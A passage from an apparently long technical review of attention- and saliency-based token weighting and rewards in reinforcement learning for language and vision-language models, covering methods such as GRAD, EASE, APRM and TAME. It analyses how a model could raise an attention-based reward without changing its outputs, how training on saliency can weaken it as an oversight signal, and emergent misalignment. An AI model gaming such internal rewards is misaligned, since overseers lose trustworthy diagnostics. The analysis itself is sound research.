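| None | 44.0 | 54.6 | 22.7 | 24.8 |
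| GRPO | 46.5 | 57.0 | 21.3 | 25.7 |
| GRPO with RAL's term | 46.1 | 57.3 | 20.3 | 25.1 |
| GRPO with a sibling's attention as target | 49.4 | 59.5 | 24.4 | 27.9 |

RAL's term made almost no difference on average across seven benchmarks. On PerceptionBench, which tests basic visual perception, both models did slightly worse with the term than with GRPO alone. Raising $\lambda$ reduced the disadvantage on benchmarks where perception had much room to improve, so the term may have shifted gains between benchmarks without increasing them overall.

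RAL's large gains did not carry over to this setting, though this is not an exact replication. The models and data differ, each result comes from one random seed, and Yang and colleagues compare attention only over the image. They also make a single pass over each batch of responses, so the term could affect training only if they split each batch into several updates.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the final answer is an ambiguous signal for training attention. A model may attend to the right object but make an arithmetic mistake, and the resulting negative advantage would push its attention away from that object.

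### Giving attention a target

Their alternative, GRAD, takes the highest-reward response to each question, averages its attention over the image, and pulls the attention of below-average responses towards that pattern, with a stronger pull for worse responses. Because the target comes from a different response, the gradient is usually nonzero from the first update, and it always points towards a pattern that accompanied a better answer.

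The choice of target mattered. When Yang and colleagues picked a response at random as the target and also compared attention over text, the smaller model's average fell to 45.5, below that of plain GRPO. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter student to match the attention of a 32-billion-parameter teacher. Adding this to ordinary distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's token probabilities, raised the V* score from 68.1 to 72.3.

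*Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more explicit target. Its method, EASE, takes boxes around the parts of each training image that support the answer and turns them into a smooth target distribution over the image. It measures the model's attention two-thirds of the way through the network and penalises its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution, but only for correct responses.

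With Qwen3-VL-4B, EASE averaged 78.8 over 11 benchmarks, against 75.7 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Slightly shifting half the boxes lowered scores only a little, but placing boxes randomly gave worse results than DAPO. Applying the penalty to wrong responses as well as correct ones cancelled EASE's gain. GRAD trains attention only on below-average responses but still improves results, perhaps because its target comes from the model's own attention.

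Hu and colleagues then tested whether the trained model relied more on the evidence it attended to. On 1,000 new examples, they either hid the evidence in the image or removed the response tokens' attention to it at the trained layer. Each test had a matching control elsewhere in the image. The table gives accuracy.

| Change | DAPO | EASE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Evidence hidden | 19.6 | 10.9 |
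| Equal area hidden elsewhere | 73.4 | 76.1 |
| Attention to evidence removed | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| Equal attention removed elsewhere | 77.6 | 80.5 |

Compared with the control, removing attention to the evidence lowered DAPO's score by 2.8 points and EASE's by 6.1. EASE training therefore made the model's answers depend more on the trained attention, as well as changing the attention map. But hiding the evidence lowered the EASE model's score by 71 points, while removing attention to it at that layer lowered the score by only 8. Most of the information evidently reached the answer by other routes, so a map from that layer still shows only a small part of what the model relies on.

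### Rewards computed from attention

A reward can also score a model's attention without any gradient passing through the attention weights. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) rewards a model for attending to the non-white pixels of physics diagrams. Adding this reward to those for format and accuracy raised the average score of Molmo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, over three benchmarks from 0.107 to 0.115, but lowered the average of a smaller Gemma 4 model from 0.209 to 0.201. Differences this small are within the variation between training runs.

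Two controls on Molmo 2 test the mask and the attention separately. Rewarding attention to randomly chosen patches instead of the non-white pixels gave averages between 0.114 and 0.121, so it made no clear difference which part of the image the reward favoured. Adding noise to the attention map before scoring it lowered the average to between 0.048 and 0.066. Lilienthal and colleagues conclude that the reward needs to reflect the model's real attention. The noise control is weak evidence for this, because a random reward can disrupt learning even if the real signal is useless. Lilienthal and colleagues also warn against reading the resulting maps as faithful explanations.

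*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (Liu, 2026) ties the reward more closely to each word's effect. The method treats attention weights as probabilities of deleting words, and rewards deletions that change a small classifier's internal summary of the text. It updates only the parameters that compute attention. Liu compared the attention maps for 100 sentences with the words human annotators had picked, and found a good match. This tests plausibility, so it doesn't show whether the maps are faithful.

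### The Attention Process Reward Model

*From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) uses a learned score instead of a fixed formula. Its Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) is a separate network with about 46 million parameters. It takes the language model's final hidden states $H$ (one vector per token) and its attention $M$, averaged over heads and the last few layers. The APRM groups the tokens into 64 learned clusters, passes information between clusters according to the attention linking them, and produces one score $S(H, M)$ for the whole response.

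To train APRM, Han and colleagues sample several solutions to each maths problem and check the answers. A ranking loss compares the scores $s^+$ and $s^-$ of a correct and an incorrect solution:

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.2-(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

If the correct solution scores 0.5 and the incorrect one 0.4, the loss is 0.1. It falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.2. A counterfactual loss of the same form, with a much smaller weight, trains APRM to score a correct solution with its original attention map at least 0.2 higher than the same solution with a damaged map. The damaged map has entries dropped, shuffled or altered with noise, while the hidden states stay the same.

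During reinforcement learning, APRM's score adjusts the advantage of response $i$:

$$A_i' = A_i + \beta\,\big(s_i-\mathrm{mean}(s)\big)$$

Suppose two right and two wrong responses have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and APRM scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. With $\beta = 0.3$, the advantages become 1.18, 0.94, −0.97 and −1.15. Every token in a response gets the same adjustment, which applies only when a problem has both right and wrong responses.

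The language model's attention changes as it trains, so Han and colleagues periodically generate new responses and update APRM with the same two losses. Researchers who train models against probes sometimes refresh the probes for the same reason.

### Does the score use attention?

Han and colleagues tested this by shuffling the attention maps while keeping the hidden states. The table shows how often APRM ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one.

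| Language model and scorer | Real attention | Shuffled attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.55% | 62.54% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no counterfactual loss | 76.43% | 76.16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.33% | 75.72% |

The drops show that the full APRM depends on attention, but the counterfactual loss had trained it to react to damaged attention maps, including shuffled ones. Without that loss, APRM almost ignored attention, yet its accuracy on real maps was only about two points lower. Most of the information it needed for ranking must therefore have been in the hidden states.

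A separate experiment with Qwen3.5-2B favours attention more strongly. A network of similar size that used only hidden states ranked 84.39% of maths pairs correctly, compared with 91.93% for APRM. That network also lacked APRM's way of grouping tokens, so attention may not account for the whole difference.

### Results of training with APRM

Han and colleagues added APRM to several reinforcement learning methods. Pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, rose by an average of 2.88 points over five comparisons. With GRPO, it rose from 52.62% to 55.97% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 61.68% to 65.06% for the larger model. Single-attempt accuracy rose by only about 0.8 points on average.

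About half of the pass@8 gain comes from AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition on which the model solved one or two more problems. The training comparisons also include neither a scorer that uses only hidden states nor one that gives random scores. The gains are therefore weak evidence that rewarding attention helped.

They also varied $\beta$ for the smaller model. These are averages over three of the four benchmarks, with the plain GRPO results for comparison:

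| $\beta$ | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 35.4 | 54.5 |
| 0.1 | 36.4 | 57.7 |
| 0.2 | 35.6 | 55.5 |
| 0.3 | 36.9 | 58.1 |
| 0.4 | 35.6 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 53.6 |

Han and colleagues conclude that a moderate value works best and that a large one weakens the reward for correct answers. The low pass@8 at 0.5 fits this, but 0.2 did worse than both 0.1 and 0.3, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

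APRM's average score rose steadily early in training and more slowly later, with jumps after each refresh because the updated scorer used a different scale. Han and colleagues interpret the rise as better reasoning by APRM's standard, but training on a score should raise it whether or not reasoning improves. They also compared APRM's scores with another language model's ratings of reasoning quality and found correlations of 0.40 and 0.36 among correct solutions. Those solutions came from the models before reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot show whether the score still tracked reasoning quality as it rose.

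### Different attention, same output

Han and colleagues justify reading attention with a proposition about a single attention head. The head's output at a position is $\sum_s \alpha_s v_s$, the average of the value vectors $v_s$ of the tokens so far, weighted by the attention weights $\alpha_s$. In a long enough text, more than one set of attention weights gives the same output.

For example, let three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In general, the proof finds numbers $u_s$, not all zero, such that

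$$\sum_s u_s v_s = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_s u_s = 0$$

Suppose the numbers $u_s$, one for each token, are not all zero but sum to zero, and the value vectors multiplied by them also sum to zero. Adding a small multiple of $u_s$ to each token's attention weight then changes the attention but leaves the output and the total weight unchanged. Such numbers always exist when the text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, so 130 tokens are enough for a head with 128-dimensional values.

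The paper argues that different internal processes can therefore produce the same text, so a reward based only on text misses information that attention contains. But in the cases the proposition covers, the head's output is the same, so nothing later in the network can differ. A reward that is higher for one set of attention weights than the other therefore rewards a difference that has no effect on the answer. The proposition also implies that a model could earn a higher score by changing its attention without changing the head's output.

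This matters for APRM because its counterfactual loss trains it to give different scores to the same hidden states when the attention differs. In the shuffling test on the smaller model, the average score fell from 0.50 to −0.96 even though the hidden states were unchanged.

Whether training would exploit this freedom depends on how the score enters the loss. If $S_\theta(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the gradient of the expected score has two parts:

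$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[S_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[S_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta S_\theta(y)\big]$$

The first part makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the score of a given response by changing the model's internals. APRM's score enters only through the advantage, so its update includes only the first part. Sampling does not make up for the missing part, because a model with fixed parameters always has the same attention for the same text. The program therefore compares different responses, but never two attention patterns for the same response. Attention can still shift as a side effect, but APRM's update does not push it directly towards higher-scoring patterns for the same text.

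RAL, GRAD and EASE do differentiate through attention, so a change in attention that doesn't affect the head's output could lower their attention losses without raising the rest of the loss. The proposition shows only that such changes exist. Making them would require adjusting query and key parameters that are shared across all texts, which would usually change other outputs too. In EASE, at least some of the change in attention affected the answers, since removing attention to the evidence did more damage after training than before.

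In their appendices, Han and colleagues prove the proposition and test whether APRM's score adds information about reasoning quality, but they don't test whether attention shifts in this way during training. This could be tested directly by running saved checkpoints on a fixed set of responses, scoring every checkpoint with the same frozen copy of APRM, and comparing the results with those for checkpoints from plain GRPO. If scores rose only in the APRM runs while the heads' outputs barely changed, the model would be earning reward through attention that had almost no effect on its answers.

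## Feedback between the weights and the model that produces them

When token weights come from the model being trained, each update changes the model that will compute the next weights. With attention-based weights, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several responses to a problem, and a checker marks them right or wrong.
2. The program reads the current model's attention over each response and gives every token a score.
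3. The scores become weights, which multiply the advantages.
4. The weighted update changes the model's parameters.
5. The changed model writes different responses and would also attend differently to the old ones, so the next scores change for both reasons.

The effect of this loop depends on whether the loss can change the weights directly and whether training on a token raises or lowers its later score.

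### When the loss can change the weights directly

As an illustration rather than evidence, suppose a text has two tokens with losses of 0.2 and 2.0. The weights are a softmax over two scores, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which start out equal, so each token has a weight of 0.5 and the total loss $L$ is 1.10. If the program doesn't detach the weights, the gradient with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = w_i(\ell_i - L)$$

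This comes to −0.45 for the first token and +0.45 for the second. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores alone moves the weights to about 0.71 and 0.29, and the loss falls to 0.72, although the model predicts neither token any better. More steps would move the loss towards 0.2 by putting nearly all the weight on the token that the model already predicted well, leaving almost no training for the token that needs it most.

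In reinforcement learning, if the loss uses log-probabilities, weight moves towards the tokens with the least left to learn. These are tokens that are already likely when the advantage is positive, and tokens that are already unlikely when it is negative.

GRPO's usual loss instead uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. Every ratio is 1 before the first update on a batch, so if the weights have a fixed total, the shortcut of moving weight between tokens cannot change the loss until the ratios differ.

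### An attention-weighted loss from an AI research system

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language models propose ideas for training methods, write the code and run the experiments. One idea from Claude-4.5-Sonnet was to use attention to find the tokens that contributed most to correct answers and give those tokens larger updates. When the system tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, accuracy reached 45.2%, compared with 48.0% for plain GRPO.

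The code multiplies each token's loss by one plus an importance score. It takes the attention map from the same pass that computes the log-probabilities and never detaches it, so gradients could have passed through the scores. However, a mistake in the code prevents this. To get a token's score, the code adds up a row of the attention map, which contains the attention that this token gives to itself and earlier tokens. Every row sums to 1, as in this invented example:

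| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| From token 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| From token 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Column sum | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | |

Every token therefore gets a score of 1 and a weight of 2. Because the sum is constant, its gradient is zero, apart from rounding. Summing the columns instead would have measured the attention each token receives, so the scores would have differed and gradients would have passed through them.

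Doubling every token's loss changes very little, because the optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients. The run was effectively plain GRPO, except that it also had to store attention maps under a fixed time limit. Its lower accuracy could come from chance or slower training, so it is not evidence against attention weights. The score was also typical of the model's ideas for new algorithms, which averaged 45.0% on this task.

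### Detached weights still change

Detaching the weights stops the gradient from flowing through them, so training can't lower the loss by adjusting them directly. In the two-token example, the loss could then fall only if the model predicted the tokens better. But the parameters that produce the predictions also produce the attention maps and gradients, so an update that changes the predictions also changes the saliency scores.

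*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) shows a similar indirect route in models that turn camera images into robot actions. The training signal could reach the visual part of the network only through attention from a set of special tokens. When the visual part had its own parameters, blocking the gradient through that attention left it untrained. When it shared parameters with the special tokens, it could still learn even with the gradient blocked, because training the tokens changed the shared parameters. A language model resembles the shared case because it uses the same parameters at every position.

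### Loops that amplify or damp themselves

Whether a detached loop grows or dies down depends on how training a token affects its next score. A simple case is a single token in a correct response, with a probability $p$ of 0.5. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

so it falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The table shows ten steps of size 1 on this logit, with the other logits held fixed and the weight detached each time. It is an illustration, not a measurement.

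| Detached weight | Weight after ten steps | Probability after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Equal to $p$ | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Equal to $1-p$ | 0.23 | 0.77 |

A weight equal to the token's probability $p$ amplifies itself, because training makes the token more likely, which raises its weight and strengthens the next update. A weight equal to $1-p$, the size of the gradient, damps itself because it shrinks as the model learns the token. Even when the weight is $p$, the updates eventually shrink, because the gradient falls faster than the weight rises.

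In a wrong response, training instead lowers the token's probability, so a weight equal to $1-p$ grows. After five steps in the same example, the weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.90 and the probability has fallen to 0.10. With a fixed weight, the probability would have fallen to 0.17. A score based on gradient size can therefore be self-correcting in right responses and self-reinforcing in wrong ones. GRPO limits how far each token's probability can move, which slows this feedback within a batch, but it can happen again in the next batch.

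*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives an amplifying loop between attention and value vectors in ordinary training, without any token weights. If the value vector that a head reads from one position reduces the loss more than the others do, gradient descent increases the attention to that position. That value vector then gets a larger share of the next update and becomes more helpful, so gradient descent increases the attention again.

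Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two positions with values of −0.1 and 0.1, and a lower output would reduce the loss. With steps of size 1 and a constant push towards lower outputs, attention to the first position rises from 0.50 to 0.52, 0.55 and then 0.58, while the gap between the two values grows from 0.2 to about 0.35. In a real network, the push weakens as the error shrinks, so the feedback stops once the model has fixed the error.

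Attention-based token weights do not necessarily amplify themselves through this loop, because they train the model's choice of a token, not the information stored at that token's position. Extra training on the word "much" might increase later attention to "much", reduce it or leave it unchanged, and no general rule determines which.

Attention-based weights could also feed back through the text the model writes, if boosted tokens become more common in later responses and are boosted again there. GRPO limits this because the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the updates to a token roughly cancel if it appears equally often in right and wrong responses, in similar contexts and with similar weights. The loop can still build up when a token is more common in right responses, whether it helped produce the answer or was just part of their style.

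Saliency guided training, by contrast, relies on an amplifying loop, since the features it overwrites tend to end up with even lower gradients.

### What stabilisers can and cannot do

Several adjustments keep a feedback loop under control. The table compares them using four tokens with invented saliency scores of 8, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. It shows how the weights of the top and bottom tokens change when training doubles the highest score to 16.

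| Method | Top token's weight | Bottom token's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Use the raw scores | 8 → 16 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Renormalise to average 1 | 3.2 → 3.6 | 0.16 → 0.09 |
| Renormalise, then cap at 2 | 2 → 2 | 0.16 → 0.09 |
| Renormalise, then average with a uniform weight of 1 | 2.1 → 2.3 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Multiply the top-ranked token by 1.5 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 1 → 1 |
| Freeze the scores, then renormalise | 3.2 → 3.2 | 0.16 → 0.16 |

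Renormalising the weights stops their total from growing, but a token with a rising score then takes weight from the others. A cap limits the highest weights, which hides any further growth in their scores, while the lowest weights keep shrinking. Mixing in uniform weights guarantees that every token gets some training, but it also dilutes the signal, whether the signal is right or wrong.

Li and colleagues, who studied the yogurt problem, use the ranking method in the fifth row. Their loop is fully live, but no token can get more than 1.5 times another's weight, so feedback can change which tokens get the boost but cannot make the boost larger. This limit is probably one reason their training stayed stable.

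Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, combine a frozen teacher with a minimum weight. They train models to read a long text in separate blocks that cannot attend to one another, which lets a program reuse its work on a block. A token's weight depends on how much the teacher's loss rises when it reads the text in blocks:

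$$w_t = \alpha\,\max\big(\ell_t^{\mathrm{block}} - \ell_t^{\mathrm{full}},\, 0\big) + \beta$$

In the settings for Qwen models, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A token whose loss rises from 1 to 3 gets a weight of 0.5, and a token whose loss stays the same or falls gets 0.1. This minimum keeps every token in training. The weights have no maximum, but training cannot push them upwards because the teacher never changes.

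### Frozen and live scores compared

In *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) compared a frozen scorer with a live one. They trained Llama-3 8B to process texts of 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and gave more weight to tokens whose probability depended on distant text. In one novel, for example, a character's name reappears after 10,000 tokens, and a model limited to the last 8,000 tokens predicts the name less well than a model with a longer context.

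A token's score is the absolute difference between its log-probabilities under a short-context model and the long-context model being trained. The frozen version uses the original model as the short-context model. The live version uses the current model with the distant text hidden. Both versions detach the token weights, so no gradient flows through them. "Sparse" weighting keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, and "dense" weighting gives every token its own weight.

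| Token weights | Long-text tasks | General knowledge (MMLU) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67.1 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Live scorer, sparse | 68.5 | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| Live scorer, dense | 67.6 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Frozen scorer, sparse | 67.7 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| Frozen scorer, dense | 67.1 | 63.1 | 65.8 |

The live scorer with sparse weights did best on long texts but lost more than three points on general knowledge. The frozen scorer with sparse weights gained less on long texts, lost nothing on general knowledge and had the best overall average. With dense weights, the live scorer was slightly better on average. Helm and colleagues also point out that freezing requires either scoring the full dataset before training, which takes time, or keeping two models during training, which doubles GPU memory use.

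Even in the frozen version, the score changes during training, because it compares the original model with the current one. Suppose the original model gives a name a probability of 0.2, and training raises the current model's probability, $p$, from 0.4 to 0.8. The score then doubles, from 0.69 to 1.39, so the loop is amplifying. But the push on the token's logit is this score, used as the weight, times $1-p$, and the shrinking $1-p$ eventually outweighs the growing score. The push rises from 0.42 at $p=0.4$ to about 0.46 at 0.5, then falls to 0.28 at 0.8 and 0.08 at 0.95.

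In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train agents on tasks such as online shopping, where the model reasons at length and then takes a short action. Their method, ActFocus, gives less weight to the reasoning and more to action tokens where a frozen reference model is uncertain, and divides the loss by the sum of the weights. The uncertainty score, called energy, is $-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$, where $z_v$ is the reference model's logit for vocabulary item $v$. The paper argues that scores from the current model drift, so weights based on them would keep changing.

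The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter model bought an item that matched the request:

| Score used to weight action tokens | Source | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Frozen reference | 36.7% |
| Entropy | Frozen reference | 30.9% |
| Log-likelihood difference | Depends on the current model | 29.4% |
| Negative log-likelihood | Current model | 26.2% |
| None: equal weights for all action tokens | – | 29.7% |

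The two frozen scores performed best, which fits the argument about drift. But frozen entropy was only about one point better than giving all action tokens equal weight, a gap that could easily be chance. Energy accounts for most of the advantage, so freezing alone does not explain it. Comparing frozen energy with energy computed from the current model would have isolated the effect of freezing.

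Strong weighting reduced success even with a frozen score. Each action token's weight ranges from 1 to $1+\beta$. Success fell from 39.8% at $\beta = 1$ to 25.4% at $\beta = 2$, below the result for equal weights. The paper's explanation is that a few uncertain tokens dominated the update. That seems doubtful, because at $\beta = 2$ no action token can have more than three times another's weight. Raising $\beta$ also shifts credit from the reasoning to the actions, which could have caused the drop. In either case, feedback cannot be the cause because the scores were frozen, so instability during training does not by itself show runaway feedback.

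### Scores from a separate model

A program can remove the feedback loop by taking its scores from one finished model and using them to train another. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) does this to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad data in one narrow area, such as wrong medical advice, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated questions.

They started with a model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on bad medical advice, and scored each token by how much that fine-tuning raised its log-probability. A token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, scored 1.39. They then trained a fresh, smaller model on the same advice, keeping all the tokens as context but giving the highest-scoring 40% zero weight in the loss. In a control run, they gave zero weight to a random 40% instead.

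The table shows how often the fresh models gave harmful answers to eight non-medical questions, with 100 answers to each:

| Tokens masked | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

In the Llama model, the highest-scoring tokens were often words of assurance, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", rather than medical terms. Masking raised the fresh model's perplexity on assurance words and similar expressions to 3.7 times that of the random-mask model, but to only 1.3 times on medical vocabulary.

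The effect is large, and a random mask of the same size did not produce it. But high-scoring tokens tended to be ones to which the original model gave low probability, so masking them removed more of the total loss than random masking did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the model learning less of the bad advice overall. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Masud and Parvez trained each version once.

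This mask might undo itself if the program kept recomputing the scores from the model being trained. Masked tokens would get low scores because the model had not learned them. The program would then unmask them, the model would start to learn them, and their scores would rise again. This damping loop would be a fault in a mask meant to keep something out of a model.

A separate scorer can go out of date, so Han and colleagues refresh their attention reward model during training, which brings back part of the feedback loop. Stabilising the weights also doesn't guarantee that the signal remains useful for overseeing the model. Keeping it useful for that purpose requires separate safeguards.

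### How far do the scores drift?

No published work appears to measure how attention or gradient scores shift during training with detached token weights. The nearest evidence from a token-weighting method is that ConfPO selects a rising share of tokens, but it selects them by their probability, not from a saliency map.

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) contains a closer measurement, although its method trains attention directly. The researchers tracked attention in a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons about images by running the same 82 correct responses through every checkpoint. Keeping the text fixed separates changes in the model from changes in what it writes. They also measured attention on V*, the benchmark of small details in large images, which they had not used in training. The trained heads' preference for the parts of the image that contained the evidence rose from 0.844 to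 0.895, and the share of attention inside those parts rose from 7.6% to 12.6%. In a control run, the preference ended almost unchanged at 0.842.

The gradients suggest why. In groups with both right and wrong responses, the outcome gradient was more than ten times as large as the gradient from the attention term. But the outcome gradient was nearly perpendicular to the direction that would move attention towards the evidence, and its effect on attention changed sign from one group to the next. The attention term's gradient was small but always moved attention in the same direction, so its effect accumulated.

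A detached token weight rescales each token's gradient from the outcome. This might affect attention no more systematically than in the control, or it might tilt the gradient consistently in one direction. Running a fixed set of responses through saved checkpoints would distinguish the two. If the top 40% of tokens at the start of training were unrelated to the top 40% at the end, the two sets would overlap by about 40%. A higher overlap would mean that the ranking had partly survived. The same comparison under plain GRPO would show how much the ranking changes without token weights.

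The closest measured case of a runaway loop is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its own confidence, either for the certainty of its predictions or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that performance rose and then fell with every such method they tested, even as the self-assigned reward kept climbing. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time, a majority-vote reward pushes that answer towards 100%, whether or not it is right. Training therefore helps when the model's early confidence matches correctness. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to parameters shared across problems. A parameter change that shifts all answers the same way raises the reward on every problem at once, and in the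 extreme the model gives the same answer to everything. Removing this shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, although in a full network, removing one shared direction moved the instability to another. Token weights also act on shared parameters, so a habit common to many responses could build up in a similar way. But as long as the weights are positive and a checker decides which responses are right, the weights cannot turn a penalty for a wrong answer into a reward.

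## Whether trained-on saliency still diagnoses the model

Training on a saliency signal can only make it less useful as a diagnostic if it was useful beforehand. Researchers were debating whether saliency signals were useful diagnostics years before anyone put attention maps into a reward, and some popular saliency maps were found to contain almost no information about the model.

### Sanity checks on saliency maps

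*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for saliency maps of image classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compares the two networks' maps. A map that hardly changes in these tests cannot help find faults in what the network learned.

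Plain gradients and Grad-CAM produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced nearly the same maps. These resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input were harder to judge. In a photo of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores stopped resembling the originals almost at once. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. On a digit with a black background, every background pixel is 0, so it scores 0 whatever the weights are. The same randomisation check would be worth running on OAR-G, which multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding and then discards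 the sign.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) reports that integrated gradients pass the sanity checks if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and that a method can pass on one task and fail on another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that it ranks the features correctly. For example, a plain gradient passes, but it is almost zero for a shortcut whose effect on the output has levelled off.

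### Does attention explain predictions?

If attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested both ideas on text classifiers. Attention agreed poorly with how much leaving out each word changed the output. Shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output, and Jain and Wallace could construct weights that highlighted different words but gave nearly the same prediction. Attention did better on these tests in simple networks that process each word separately.

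The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that Serrano and Smith later had to remove many words before a classifier changed its decision, although the most attended words did matter more than the least attended. It also reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter found uniform attention worked about as well as learned attention on some datasets. Shuffling the weights should have little effect on a task that hardly needs attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also moved learned attention weights into a simpler network, which then did much better than when trained alone, so the weights did contain useful information about the words. In 2024, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* still found no conclusive theoretical support for either side.

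*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a weight to each of a language model's attention heads so that the combined score predicts how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. This does about as well as a method that runs many removals for every example, though the paper calls attention an "imperfect proxy" because it misses interactions between tokens.

Averages of raw attention are a worse guide to what the model relies on. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head and layer, which raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions from GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve, those from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model may have got slightly worse, and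 a fourth model's gains and losses cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries, however, improved prediction. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what the network computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive.

That result fits the doubts about newlines and commas in attention-weighted training, but the experiment was crude. The increase was modest, the researchers verified it only at a distance of five tokens, and the experiment treated all heads alike. Li and colleagues' token weights also stopped working when they averaged all the heads. Overall, attention from well-chosen heads is a partial guide to what a model relies on, so training on it could make it a less reliable one.

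### One kind of training, four measures

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, November 2026) tests that damage most directly, by examining whether training on explanations changes what a network relies on or only how its explanations look.

They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. Each training set contained one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background that tended to appear with a type of garment, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of images. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, and an image transformer that other researchers had pretrained on photographs.

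Four objectives used the outline of the garment in different ways. Two change the input:

- **Sufficiency** trains the network to name the garment on a plain background.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to be unsure when a disc covers the garment.

The other two act on the input gradient, rescaled so that each map sums to one:

- **Invariance** penalises the share of the map that lies outside the garment.
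- **Alignment** rewards similarity between the map and the outline.

A fifth run combined all four. The researchers then measured each trained network in four ways.

| What it tests | Measure |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy on images where the shortcut is random |
| Reliance | Accuracy on the garment alone, minus accuracy on the shortcut alone |
| Plausibility | Share of the map inside the garment |
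| Faithfulness | Whether deleting high-scoring pixels changes the prediction sooner than deleting low-scoring ones |

The faithfulness score deletes pixels in $n$ steps, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. After step $i$, $M_i$ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction in the highest-first run and 0 if not, and $L_i$ is the same for the lowest-first run. The score is

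$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

The weights $w_i$ shrink quickly, so early steps count most. Suppose there are four steps, and the prediction stays the same through three steps of lowest-first deletion. If it changes at the first step of highest-first deletion, the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. If it changes at the second step instead, the score is only 0.55.

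### What moved and what didn't

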